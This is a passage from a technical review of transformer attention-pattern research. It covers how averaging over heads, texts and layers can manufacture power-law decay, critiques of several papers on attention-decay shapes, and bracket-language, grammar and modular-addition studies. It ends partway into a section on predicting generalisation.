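Researchers can directly compare the single decay rate of a one-head Mess3 model with the predicted rate. A language model has hundreds of heads, and researchers usually average over them to measure how attention fades with distance, but the averaged curve can have a shape that no single head has.

### A power law made of exponentials

Suppose that attention in every head decays exponentially with distance $d$, but that each head has its own rate $k$:

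$$w_k(d) = k\,e^{-kd}$$

The factor $k$ in front makes each head's weights add up to one, treating distance as continuous. Suppose also that the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, so that slow heads outnumber fast ones. The average over heads is then

$$\bar{w}(d) = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\mu}\,e^{-k/\mu}\; k\,e^{-kd}\,dk = \frac{1}{\mu}\int_0^\infty k\,e^{-k(d+1/\mu)}\,dk = \frac{1}{\mu\,(d+1/\mu)^2} = \frac{\mu}{(1+\mu d)^2}$$

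The third step uses $\int_0^\infty k\,e^{-ak}\,dk = 1/a^2$. When $\mu d$ is much larger than 1, the average is close to $1/(\mu d^2)$, which is a power law: each doubling of the distance divides the weight by four. Yet every head in the model is exponential. (Counting whole tokens instead of continuous distance gives $\mu/[(1+\mu d)(1+\mu d+\mu)]$, which has the same tail.)

For $\mu = 1$ the values are:

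| Distance | Average over heads | Head with $k=1$ | Head with $k=0.1$ | Slowest heads that supply half the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.368 | 0.090 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.061 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.00005 | 0.037 | 14% |
| 20 | 0.0023 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.014 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.00038 | $2\times10^{-22}$ | 0.0007 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.00010 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | 0.000005 | 2% |

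At long distances, most of the average comes from a few heads whose attention decays slowly. In a model with 144 heads, two or three of these would account for half the attention at 100 tokens, and one could infer almost nothing about the other heads from the averaged curve.

The exponent of 2 comes from the assumed distribution of rates. Other distributions give other exponents, because for every positive $\gamma$

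$$d^{-\gamma} = \frac{1}{\Gamma(\gamma)}\int_0^\infty k^{\gamma-1}e^{-kd}\,dk$$

where $\Gamma(\gamma)$ is a constant. Every power law is thus a weighted mixture of exponentials, and no measured exponent can rule a mixture out. Nor does the mixture need many components. *VORT* (2026), a design for giving language models a power-law memory, builds its power law from 15 exponentials. In one of its tests, on copying labels from more than 2,000 tokens back, this version scored 82.7% and a version with a single exponential 58.4%.

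Psychologists met the same problem in studies of memory. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of the human sense of balance, fitted both curves to each participant and found that the power function's error was on average 31% larger. In a single fit to all 921 data points, the two errors were almost equal. But averaging does not always explain why a power function fits well. In *Between the lines*, a study of memory for a story, the power function explained more of the variation in individuals as well as in the group.

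The artefact also needs enough slowly decaying components. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined how often language models succeed at a task when they get many attempts. For each problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while the same measure for the average success rate falls as a power law. The average for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, didn't follow a power law because the model had too few very hard problems.

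A researcher can test for the artefact in attention by fitting an exponential and a power law to each head separately, then comparing the fits at longer distances than those used to make them. Doubling the distance makes the difference between the two curves clear. The average in the table falls to 27% of its value from 10 to 20 tokens and to 26% from 20 to 40, while the head with $k = 0.1$ falls to 37% and then to 14%. If the exponential fits better in most heads, and averaging the fitted exponentials reproduces the overall curve, the power law is a result of averaging over heads. A good exponential fit to the average would not be reliable evidence about individual heads either, since a few dominant heads could produce it.

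### Averaging over texts and positions

A power law in a single head may still come from mixing, because the curve for one head is usually an average over many texts. If the head's decay rate varies between texts, the calculation above applies with texts in place of heads. Averaging can also make a head that responds to content look positional. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the matching opening bracket. Averaged over closing brackets, its weight at each distance equals the share of closing brackets whose partner is that far back. This average may decay smoothly even though every row has a single spike, because the curve reflects the spacing of brackets in the texts rather than a positional preference in the head. Looking at individual rows would reveal this.

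Averages over query positions mix rows of different lengths. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that when a head's scores depend only on distance, the weight on its preferred distance always shrinks as the context grows. Suppose that distance scores 4 and all the others score 0. In a row of $L$ tokens, the preferred token then receives

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + L - 1}$$

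which is 86% for 10 tokens, 36% for 100 and 5% for 1,000. The head has the same preference in every row, but its average weight depends on which rows the researcher included. Long distances also exist only in late rows, which is why a uniform head seemed to favour nearby tokens. Comparing distances within the same rows avoids this.

A few positions can also dominate an average. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged attention over all layers and heads at 30 random query positions per text. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average at exactly 100 tokens back was 3.7 times the average at 5. They trace the jump to queries exactly 100 tokens after the first token, which is an attention sink, and they exclude that distance. If the first token receives 57% of attention, as Vig and Belinkov measured in GPT-2 small,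 about one such query in 40 would be enough to produce the smaller jump that Dangal and Shakya found in GPT-2.

### Averaging over heads, layers and models

Attention heads in the same layer can depend on position in quite different ways. A forum post, *positional kernels of attention heads*, separates the part of each score in GPT-2 small that depends on position and applies the softmax to that part alone. Of the twelve heads in the first layer, three attend locally, seven have attention that decays slowly with distance, and two attend almost uniformly. Their average drops steeply, then declines slowly, then levels off, although no single head goes through all three stages.

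Averaging distance also hides this variety. Vig and Belinkov found that the mean attention distance of heads in GPT-2 small had a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens. Some heads may have no distance to average. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes a design in which a head reads from the latest position whose key exactly matches its query. In its largest model, 56 of 576 heads never had a match, so a mean distance for that model leaves them out.

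In the two-headed Mess3 models, averaging over heads can support the wrong theory. When the eigenvalue is −0.5, one head can attend to even distances and the other to odd distances, with opposed value vectors. The average of their weights then halves with every step back, which is the smooth decay one would expect from an eigenvalue of +0.5. The average hides both the gaps in each head's attention and the difference in sign.

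Pooling layers can reverse a relation. Take two layers with three heads each, and compare the heads' decay rates with some other property:

| Layer | Decay rates | Other property |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Second | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 |

Within each layer, heads with a higher rate always have a lower value of the other property. But across all six heads, the rank correlation is +0.54, because both quantities are larger in the second layer. Finding out how heads differ within a layer requires calculating the correlation within that layer, or comparing each head with its layer's average.

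A decay curve can change with depth even in an untrained model. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) measures how a prompt's effect on internal states, rather than its attention weight, fades as the text continues. Uniform attention offers a simple explanation for the first layer. A head that attends equally to all tokens gives a prompt of $P$ tokens a share $P/(P+t)$ of its attention after $t$ more tokens, which approaches a power law with exponent 1. In the untrained models, the measured exponent was 0.82 in layer 1, 0.65 in layer 2 and 0.47 in layer 6. A single exponent for a whole model would mix these, and even a good power-law fit wouldn't show that training produced the decay.

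Averaging over models also requires deciding which heads correspond, which is difficult even between training runs of the same design. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes comparing heads by what they do, when they develop in training, where they are in the model, which other components they interact with and how their weights are arranged. It applies these criteria to heads that attend to the previous token, in several training runs of four sizes of Pythia. Averaging over heads with the same function is at least meaningful, but a function that only some runs develop would drop out of the comparison, so the result should include the number of runs without such a head.

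### Attention rollout and the size of value vectors

A token can also affect a later one indirectly, through a third token in an earlier layer. In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to follow such routes. They averaged the heads of each layer into one pattern $\bar{A}^{(l)}$, gave equal weight to the identity matrix $I$ to represent what stays in the residual stream, and multiplied the layers together:

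$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{(L)} + I\right)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{(1)} + I\right)$$

With three tokens and two layers of uniform heads, the third token's row is $(1/6, 1/6, 2/3)$ in each factor and $(0.32, 0.24, 0.44)$ in the product. The second token gets the lowest weight, although every head weights all visible tokens equally. The first token gets more because the second also attends to it, and the third gets more from its own residual stream.

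This small valley resembles a known weakness of language models called "lost in the middle", in which they retrieve information from the middle of a long text less well than from either end. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, multiplies uniform attention patterns in much the same way and argues that the valley exists before any training or position encoding. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a version of rollout that accounts for the residual stream. Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, in *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, derive the valley from a model of tokens as interacting particles. Correctly predicting a valley is therefore only weak support for a theory, unless the theory also predicts something about the valley that these accounts do not.

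Rollout has all the problems of averaging over heads. It treats each head as reading equally from everything the heads in the layer below wrote, though a head's weights may filter out most of it. It also splits weight equally between attention and the residual stream, which is a convention, and it leaves out the MLPs.

Nor do raw weights show how much a head moves from each position. Also in 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

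$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert = A_{ij}\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

Multiplying a token's attention weight by the length of its transformed value vector gives the size of its contribution. A token with weight 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, less than the 0.2 from a token with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 2. Kobayashi and colleagues found that much of BERT's heavy attention to separator markers contributed little because the markers' vectors were short. This correction, which Maiorca and colleagues also used, still ignores the vectors' directions, so in the Mess3 model with two opposed heads it would add contributions that cancel.

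### Power law or plateau

Published accounts disagree about how attention fades with distance. *Predicting How Transformers Attend* (2026), self-published on the open repository Zenodo, argues for a power law. Neither it nor its sequel has been peer reviewed. The paper starts from rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that attention scores depend on distance. It argues that RoPE constrains the average logarithm of the distance. Among all distributions that satisfy such a constraint, the one with the highest entropy is a power law $d^{-\gamma}$. A constraint on the average distance itself would give an exponential instead, so the derivation depends on justifying the choice of the logarithm.

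The predicted exponent is

$$\gamma = \frac{2\theta - T\sqrt{2}}{2\theta + T\sqrt{2}}$$

where $\theta$ is the constant that sets RoPE's rotation speeds and $T$ is the length of text in the evaluation. The paper reports that a power law beat an exponential in 54 of 56 measurements and that exponents varied little between layers in five models. A mixture of exponential heads would also beat a single exponential, and if the layers had similar mixtures, their exponents would be similar too. The headline median error of 4.3% refers to nine cases that the paper classes as non-anomalous, out of a panel of 56.

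A small experiment provides more persuasive evidence. Models trained with $\theta$ set to 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 had exponents within 5.07% of the formula's predictions. But for texts of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts 0.75, 0.97 and 1.00, and the last two differ by less than the largest reported error. At that length, only the smallest $\theta$ would give a clearly different prediction.

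By contrast, *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) holds that, apart from sinks, attention weights decay exponentially or faster with distance. For a proof, it assumes that the weights stay below a curve that shrinks by a constant factor per token, with a different factor in each layer. The paper's reason is that attention scores fall roughly linearly or more slowly with distance, and the softmax turns this into exponential decay. This argument works only for the linear case. If the score falls as $-\gamma \ln d$, which is slower than linear, the softmax gives $e^{-\gamma \ln d} = d^{-\gamma}$, a power law. Plotting the scores of single heads before the softmax could settle part of the disagreement.

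Dangal and Shakya describe their averages as an exponential decline followed by a plateau, but did not fit a curve. Their figures for GPT-2 allow a rough check. The third column below shows a weight inversely proportional to distance, scaled to match the measurement at 5 tokens. The fourth shows an exponential that passes through the first two measurements and levels off at 0.0015, close to the lowest measured value.

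| Distance | Measured average | $0.092/d$ | Exponential with plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0184 | 0.0184 | 0.0184 |
| 10 | 0.0089 | 0.0092 | 0.0089 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.0029 |
| 35 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0016 |
| 50 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
| 80 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
| 95 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |

Up to 50 tokens, the power law with one adjustable number fits much better than the exponential with three. A slower exponential would come closer in the middle of that range but miss the first drop. Beyond 50 tokens, the simple power law fails and a plateau fits better. Between 80 and 95 tokens, the average rises in all three models with full figures, which neither curve predicts. This may reflect attention to other tokens near the start of the text. The same data could therefore support either curve, depending on the range of distances.

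Dangal and Shakya warn that averaging over all heads hides differences between them, and that part of the decline comes from softmax arithmetic. They also doubt that the curve matters for performance. In a test of retrieving a name from among distractors, OPT-1.3B scored 84.0% at 80 tokens and LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 58.5%. They count this against a link because LLaMA's average attention falls more steeply, but if there were a link, a steeper fall should mean worse retrieval, which is what they found. Their better evidence is that both models improved with distance while average attention shrank, with OPT rising from 36.0% at 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80. This evidence is still confounded, because the spacing between the facts grew as well.

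Two other papers use the term "power law" for something else. *Power Law Guided Dynamic Sifting for Efficient Attention* (2025) avoids averaging by fitting each prompt, layer and head separately, but it fits quantiles of the attention scores against the number of tokens generated so far, not distance. A uniform head follows such a law perfectly, because each of its weights is $1/i$ at step $i$. In *Attention's Gravitational Field*, Zhang (2026) builds a power-law factor into a three-layer translation model, by analogy with gravity, and multiplies the score by it before the softmax. At long distances the score therefore approaches zero, and the weights level off instead of following a power law. A variant of ALiBi, which penalises distance linearly, reached almost the same accuracy (70.48% to 70.45%).

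| Work | Unit or average | Proposed shape | How it judged the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicting How Transformers Attend* | Whole models and layers | Power law in distance | Fit compared with an exponential |
| *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* | Layers | Exponential or faster, beyond sinks | Assumed as an upper limit for a proof |
| Dangal and Shakya | All layers and heads together | Exponential, then plateau | Description of the averages, no fit |
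| *Power Law Guided Dynamic Sifting for Efficient Attention* | Single prompts, layers and heads | Power law in generation steps | Median $R^2$ between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Zhang | Factor built into each head | Power law inside the score | Translation accuracy |

These results don't yet contradict one another, because each describes a different quantity. A fair comparison would fit both curves, and a mixture of exponentials, to single heads at fixed query positions, and would treat attention sinks the same way in every fit.

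### A test from conformal field theory

A theory can also predict how heads differ, which avoids averaging their curves. Umphrey and Umphrey tested such a theory in 2026, in another self-published, unreviewed paper on Zenodo. They borrow from conformal field theory, the branch of physics that describes systems with no characteristic length scale. In such systems, the correlation between two points typically falls with distance $d$ as $d^{-2\Delta}$, where the constant $\Delta$ is the conformal weight. They treat the attention between two tokens as such a correlation, and the start of the text as a physical boundary that strengthens attention near it.

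They measured $\Delta$ for each head on short sequences of random tokens. The theory predicts that in long texts, heads with a larger $\Delta$ will have a deeper "valley", a measure related to the lost-in-the-middle effect. They decided before the test that a model would pass if the rank correlation between $\Delta$ and valley depth across its heads was at least 0.50, with a p-value of at most 0.00001. Six of seven models passed. Pythia-2.8B failed with a correlation of 0.46, and an analysis by layer traced the failure to layers 22 to 27.

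The analysis by layer is useful for finding out why the prediction failed, but it can't be used as support for the prediction, because removing the layers that lower a correlation will raise it in any model.

Umphrey and Umphrey then fitted the theory's full curve to the heads of Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, adding a parameter $\lambda$ for the boundary (unrelated to the eigenvalue in Mess3). The full curve fit between 88% and 94% of the heads they class as conformal better than a plain power law did. But the extra parameter gives it an advantage, and neither curve is the exponential expected from a mixture. $\lambda$ correlated negatively with valley depth in most layers of both models, the opposite of the prediction. The original correlation also weakened when they took $\Delta$ from the full curve. If $\Delta$ causes the valley, a cleaner estimate of $\Delta$ should normally strengthen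 that correlation. Perhaps the plain power-law exponent had absorbed some of the boundary's effect, and the original correlation depended on that.

Passing the first test was weak evidence for field theory. A head whose attention drops quickly at short range will often have little left for the middle of a long text, whatever causes the drop. Any theory in which a head's short-range and long-range behaviour go together predicts a positive rank correlation. Ranks also ignore the values of $\Delta$. Umphrey and Umphrey compare these with 1/4, which *A line of CFTs* (2017) gives as the value for the standard case of the SYK model, a physical model of many interacting particles. The fuller curve brought the estimates closer to 1/4, but the average can be near 1/4 even if few heads have that value. If all of them had it, $\Delta$ would not vary and so could not correlate with anything. The theory's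 prediction about the sign of $\lambda$ was more specific, and it was wrong.

GPT-Neo illustrates how mixing different kinds of heads can inflate such a result. Umphrey and Umphrey report a correlation of 0.96 for it and two distinct groups of heads in alternating layers. GPT-Neo alternates layers that attend to the whole text with layers that attend only to the last 256 tokens, which may well explain the groups. If half the heads in a model have a high $\Delta$ and a deep valley, the other half have a low $\Delta$ and a shallow valley, and the two quantities are unrelated within each half, then the rank correlation across all heads is 0.75, far above the pass mark. They also use GPT-Neo as a matched control for Pythia-2.8B, since it has the same training data and is about the same size, but the difference in layer design makes it a poor match.

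The p-value requirement added almost nothing. If all 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B were treated as independent, a correlation of about 0.14 would satisfy it. But heads in a layer read the same residual stream and train together, so the 1,024 heads carry less information than 1,024 independent observations. If only the 32 layers were independent, even a correlation of 0.50 would fail the requirement, with a p-value of about 0.004. Resampling whole layers rather than single heads would give a more realistic interval for one model.

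Heads are suitable units for a claim about Pythia-2.8B, provided the analysis allows for their dependence. Umphrey and Umphrey's claim is about trained transformers in general, so its units are models. Six of the seven models passed, which would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 42% to nearly 100% even if the models were independent draws. The models are not independent, because three belong to the Pythia family and GPT-Neo was trained on the same data as Pythia.

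## Models trained on tasks with known structure

Researchers who train small transformers from scratch can test a theory on hundreds of independent models, rather than the seven that Umphrey and Umphrey had. If they also design the training data, as Piotrowski and colleagues did with Mess3, they know for certain what structure attention is supposed to follow.

Researchers usually pick a task with known rules, train many models that differ only in their random seeds or a few settings, and compare attention with the predicted pattern in every model that has learned the task. For a string of brackets, the task's definition determines which earlier bracket a head should attend to, whereas people can disagree about which earlier word it should attend to in ordinary text. Training many models also shows whether a pattern is typical or an accident of one run.

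A small model trained on a task with known structure learns only that task, from data with one kind of regularity, so it can rely on a method that would fail on ordinary text. How often an attention pattern appears in such models is therefore weak evidence of how often it appears in a language model trained on web text with hundreds of heads.

### The pattern expected for brackets

Strings of correctly matched brackets form a Dyck language. A program can check them with a stack, and Yao and colleagues' hand-built transformer does the equivalent with a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. In 2020, Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such "stack-like" patterns in trained models. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether a model must have this pattern and whether training usually produces it.

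Their proof concerns two-layer transformers and assumes that the first layer's output at each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The assumption makes the result stronger, because dropping it only adds ways to solve the task.

Suppose the model has just read a closing bracket at position $i$, and at least one earlier bracket is still open. Somewhere before it stands a matched pair, with its opener at $o$ and its closer at $c$. In the notation used earlier, the second-layer head takes from this pair

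$$g = e^{s_{io}}\,u_o + e^{s_{ic}}\,u_c$$

where $s$ is a score and $u$ is a value vector after the output matrix has acted on it. The softmax would divide by the sum of the exponentials, but in the architecture that Wen and colleagues study, a normalisation step rescales the head's output anyway, so only its direction matters.

Now insert $\beta$ further copies of the same pair. They are already matched, so the correct next bracket does not change. The other brackets keep their types and depths, so their contribution, $v$, stays the same too. After normalisation the head's output is

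$$\frac{v + \beta g}{\lVert v + \beta g \rVert}$$

If $g$ is not zero, this approaches $g/\lVert g \rVert$ as $\beta$ grows, a limit that does not depend on $v$. Only $v$ carries information about which bracket is still open, so with enough inserted pairs, the model would make the same prediction for a string that needs `)` and one that needs `]`. A model that is right at every length must therefore have $g = 0$.

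For the two terms to cancel, the value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the attention weights must satisfy

$$\frac{A_{io}}{A_{ic}} = \frac{\lVert u_c \rVert}{\lVert u_o \rVert}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the destination $i$, so if one closing bracket gives `[` twice the weight of its partner `]`, every other closing bracket must do the same. This balance condition fixes the ratio of weights within each matched pair, but not how attention is divided between pairs or among the brackets still open. A stack-like head nearly meets the condition because it gives matched brackets almost no weight, which leaves little to cancel.

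Uniform attention also meets the condition, because the ratio is always 1. In `( [ ]` with a start marker in front, each of the four tokens gets a weight of 1/4. If `[` and `]` have equal and opposite value vectors, and the marker's is zero, only the contribution of `(` remains. Adding ten more copies of `[ ]` would reduce the weight of `(` to 1/24 but leave the direction of its contribution unchanged, and normalisation would restore the length. When several brackets are still open, each combination of type and depth has its own direction, and the MLP selects the one at the current depth. The model still finds the correct bracket, but it does so through the value vectors and the MLP, whereas a stack-like model uses the attention pattern.

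Wen and colleagues' proof that balance is sufficient assumes that the first-layer vectors are linearly independent, and it uses a value matrix and a six-layer MLP constructed for the purpose. The proof also depends on their architecture, which normalises the head's output before adding the token's own vector. GPT models add first, so a contribution that has shrunk to 1/24 stays small next to the token's own vector, and the proof fails. Wen and colleagues argue that a similar balance would still be necessary in GPT models.

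They also prove an approximate version for models that are nearly optimal on strings of length $N$. The effect of one matched pair must then be at most a constant divided by $N$, relative to the contribution of a short reference string. This version should apply to real training, but its conditions are very strict. With two bracket types, and openers and closers equally likely, the permitted loss shrinks as $16^{-N}$. For a maximum depth of four, $N$ must exceed 32, so the model must be within about $10^{-39}$ of the optimum. The theorem explains why balance should help, but no ordinary trained network gets that close to the optimum.

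### What trained bracket models do

Training might still tend to produce the stack-like pattern, even though other patterns have been proven to work. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained models with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four. Every model predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on similar strings, and those with attention fixed to be uniform exceeded 99%.

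Most of the learned patterns were not stack-like. Wen and colleagues set no threshold for the term and report no count, so their result does not give a rate that another study could compare with its own. What they do measure is how much the patterns differ between training runs. For two patterns they add up the squared differences over all cells, and then average over pairs drawn from 40 random initialisations:

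| Models | Average difference on one 16-bracket string |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |

Two runs of the standard design thus differ almost as much as two random patterns. Restricting the first layer removes most of the difference, which suggests that much of the variety in the second layer comes from variety in the first layer's output. Trained patterns can also differ by more than random ones. Two heads differ by 2 in every row where they put all their weight on different tokens, while random patterns spread their weight and so never differ that much. In a separate experiment with three-layer models, the third layer's patterns differed by about 24 to 26, against 3.33 for random ones. The measure depends on both how much the patterns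 disagree and how sharp they are, and a high value does not identify the pattern in any model.

Attention can also look structured when that structure doesn't help with the task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, a task that requires only the current token. The model reached over 90% accuracy even though one head appears to attend to closing brackets, presumably because the residual stream can do the copying without that head.

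The balance condition predicted accuracy on long strings better than the stack-like pattern did. Wen and colleagues tested models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Among models with the restricted first layer, those that violated balance more tended to be less accurate on these strings. Penalizing models during training whenever a prefix of matched brackets changed their output made them more balanced and more accurate at that length.

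This evidence has two weaknesses. The correlation between balance and accuracy disappeared in further experiments with unfinished strings, although the penalty still helped. The penalty also trains the model directly to ignore matched brackets, which is most of what it must do to process long strings. The penalty could improve accuracy through the MLP or the first layer as well as through balanced attention.

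*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) rewrites trained transformers as short programs. For a one-layer, one-head model trained on brackets nested at most two deep, the program's answers matched the model's in every test. The paper cites Wen and colleagues' finding that transformers can handle limited nesting depth with unbalanced attention, and adds that the imbalance may eventually cause errors on longer inputs.

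By contrast, the models that Sharma and colleagues studied rely on attention to the matching opener. These also have two layers and one head, but they learned 20 bracket types and ten levels of depth. Their accuracy was between 98.2% and 100% on brackets that close at least ten positions after they open. The larger task may explain the difference in attention. The construction in Wen and colleagues' proof needs a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. Two types and four depths make eight combinations, which fit easily into vectors with 50 components. Twenty types and ten depths make 200, but the vectors in Sharma and colleagues' models have at most 64 components. A model that can't represent all the open brackets separately in one sum would benefit more from attending to the matching opener. Training models with the same architecture on a growing number of bracket types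 would test this explanation.

### Grammars with hidden boundaries

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, chose data generated by context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that replace one symbol with several. Unlike brackets, the tokens in this data don't mark where units begin and end. The grammars have seven levels. Each symbol becomes two or three symbols on the next level, and the bottom level of the main grammars uses only three different tokens. A typical string has 200 to 350 tokens. The same short stretch of tokens can come from different symbols, so a parser can't tell where a unit ends from nearby tokens alone.

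The textbook way to parse a sequence is dynamic programming. The parser works out which symbols could have produced each short stretch, stores the answers, and combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. Allen-Zhu and Li proposed that a transformer does something similar. To combine a unit ending at position $i$ with the next one, ending at $j$, the model at $j$ must read what it stored at $i$. The theory therefore predicts attention from the end of one unit to the end of a neighbouring one.

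Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small on 4.9 billion tokens. Attention appeared to depend mostly on distance. They then subtracted each head's average attention at each distance, the positional baseline described earlier. The remaining attention was highest on tokens that end a unit and fell sharply one position to either side. It was higher when the destination token also ended a unit, and higher for the nearest such end than for more distant ones. Comparing immediate neighbours is a good safeguard against the flaw in the distance baseline, because a token and its neighbour occur in rows of almost the same length and the flaw affects both equally.

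Attention therefore follows the hidden structure of the grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison models help test whether the models need this attention. In one, attention weights can depend only on the distance between tokens. In another, every head has a fixed window and weights all the tokens in it equally. Neither can selectively attend to the end of a unit. The table gives the divergence from the true next-token probabilities on the easiest and hardest of five related grammars. Its last column shows how accurately a probe of the final layer identified the symbol one level below the root of the hardest grammar.

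| Attention | Divergence, easiest | Divergence, hardest | Probe, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, learned positions | 0.00008 | 0.00455 | 85.9% |
| Relative positions | 0.00011 | 0.00043 | 93.5% |
| Rotary positions | 0.00009 | 0.00060 | 94.2% |
| Distance only | 0.00009 | 0.00093 | 93.9% |
| Fixed uniform windows | 0.00004 | 0.00112 | 93.5% |

On the easiest grammar, the model with fixed windows had the lowest divergence from the true distribution. On the hardest, its divergence was still about a quarter of the ordinary GPT-2 design's, though its wider layers may have helped. Attention that responds to the text did have an advantage on the hardest grammar, where the model with relative positions had less than half the divergence of the model that uses distance alone.

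The probe results weaken part of the argument for dynamic programming. Allen-Zhu and Li treat the presence of grammatical symbols in the final layer as evidence that the model stores what the algorithm needs. But the symbols are just as easy to read from models whose attention can't follow the grammar, and a probe on a random network reaches 68.6% accuracy. Their presence therefore doesn't show that the model obtained them by reading from one boundary to another. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that identifying a specific algorithm is close to impossible, because dynamic programming has exponentially many implementations. They also trained each model only once, so we don't know how much the pattern varies between runs.

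Allen-Zhu and Li find attention that follows the structure and Wen and colleagues mostly don't, but they use different measures. Wen and colleagues look for a particular stack-like pattern in single heads and compare it across training runs. Allen-Zhu and Li subtract the effect of distance on attention and average the remainder over many pairs of tokens. This average can favour boundaries even if no single row of the attention matrix looks like a parse. Allen-Zhu and Li show that boundary attention occurs, while Wen and colleagues show that a model can do without the stack-like pattern and usually does. In both studies, models with fixed uniform attention learned the task, so learning it does not require attention to follow the task's structure.

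The success of fixed attention on tasks with known structure may not carry over to real text. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that their two restricted designs perform much worse than the others when trained on real text.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The algorithm inside a trained model is hard to identify for brackets and grammars, but addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, is simple enough to work out in more detail. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on such sums, for example $8 + 6 = 2$ on a twelve-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues had already described one solution in a one-layer transformer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) outlines the steps of that solution. The model turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations with a trigonometric identity, and rotates back by each possible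 answer to find which one fits.

For 8 and 6 the angles are 240° and 180°. They sum to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. Writing $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the angles, it needs quantities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

Each of these terms is the product of a quantity that depends on one number and a quantity that depends on the other. An attention head with fixed weights only adds values, but one whose weights depend on the input can help form these products. It does so by multiplying a weight computed from one number by a value computed from the other.

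The alternative is the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the average of the two points on the circle:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

A head that gives both numbers equal weight computes this average whatever the numbers are. For 8 and 6 the average lies at 210°, and later layers can recover the answer by doubling the angle to 420°. The method fails when the two points are opposite each other. The points for 8 and 2 average to the centre of the circle, as do those for 9 and 3, although the sums differ. A network that uses this method therefore needs several circles on which the numbers are arranged differently.

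Zhong and colleagues found that models switch abruptly between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as network width and attention strength change. Many models also run several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side. Accuracy on the task doesn't show which algorithm a model uses. If a theory derives the Clock and predicts that attention will vary with the numbers being added, that prediction fails in a model with nearly constant attention. The Clock is still a correct way to add, though, and another model may use it.

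The Clock and Pizza algorithms can be described as the same algorithm at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined one of the Pizza models, which adds numbers modulo 59. One cluster of its neurons responds to about every fourth number, other clusters respond at other spacings, and together the clusters single out one answer. The paper finds the same arrangement in Clock models and describes both algorithms as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisions. A theory stated at that level would correctly describe both kinds of model, but it would not predict an attention pattern.

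### Attention as a predictor of generalisation

If equally accurate models can work differently internally, the difference may show on inputs unlike the training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether attention patterns can predict how a model will behave on such inputs. Their models classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, valid strings are properly nested, and invalid ones have unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model can therefore classify all of these strings correctly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. The two rules disagree on strings such as `())(`, which has two of each parenthesis but closes one before opening it. Li and colleagues kept 1,000 such strings for the test.

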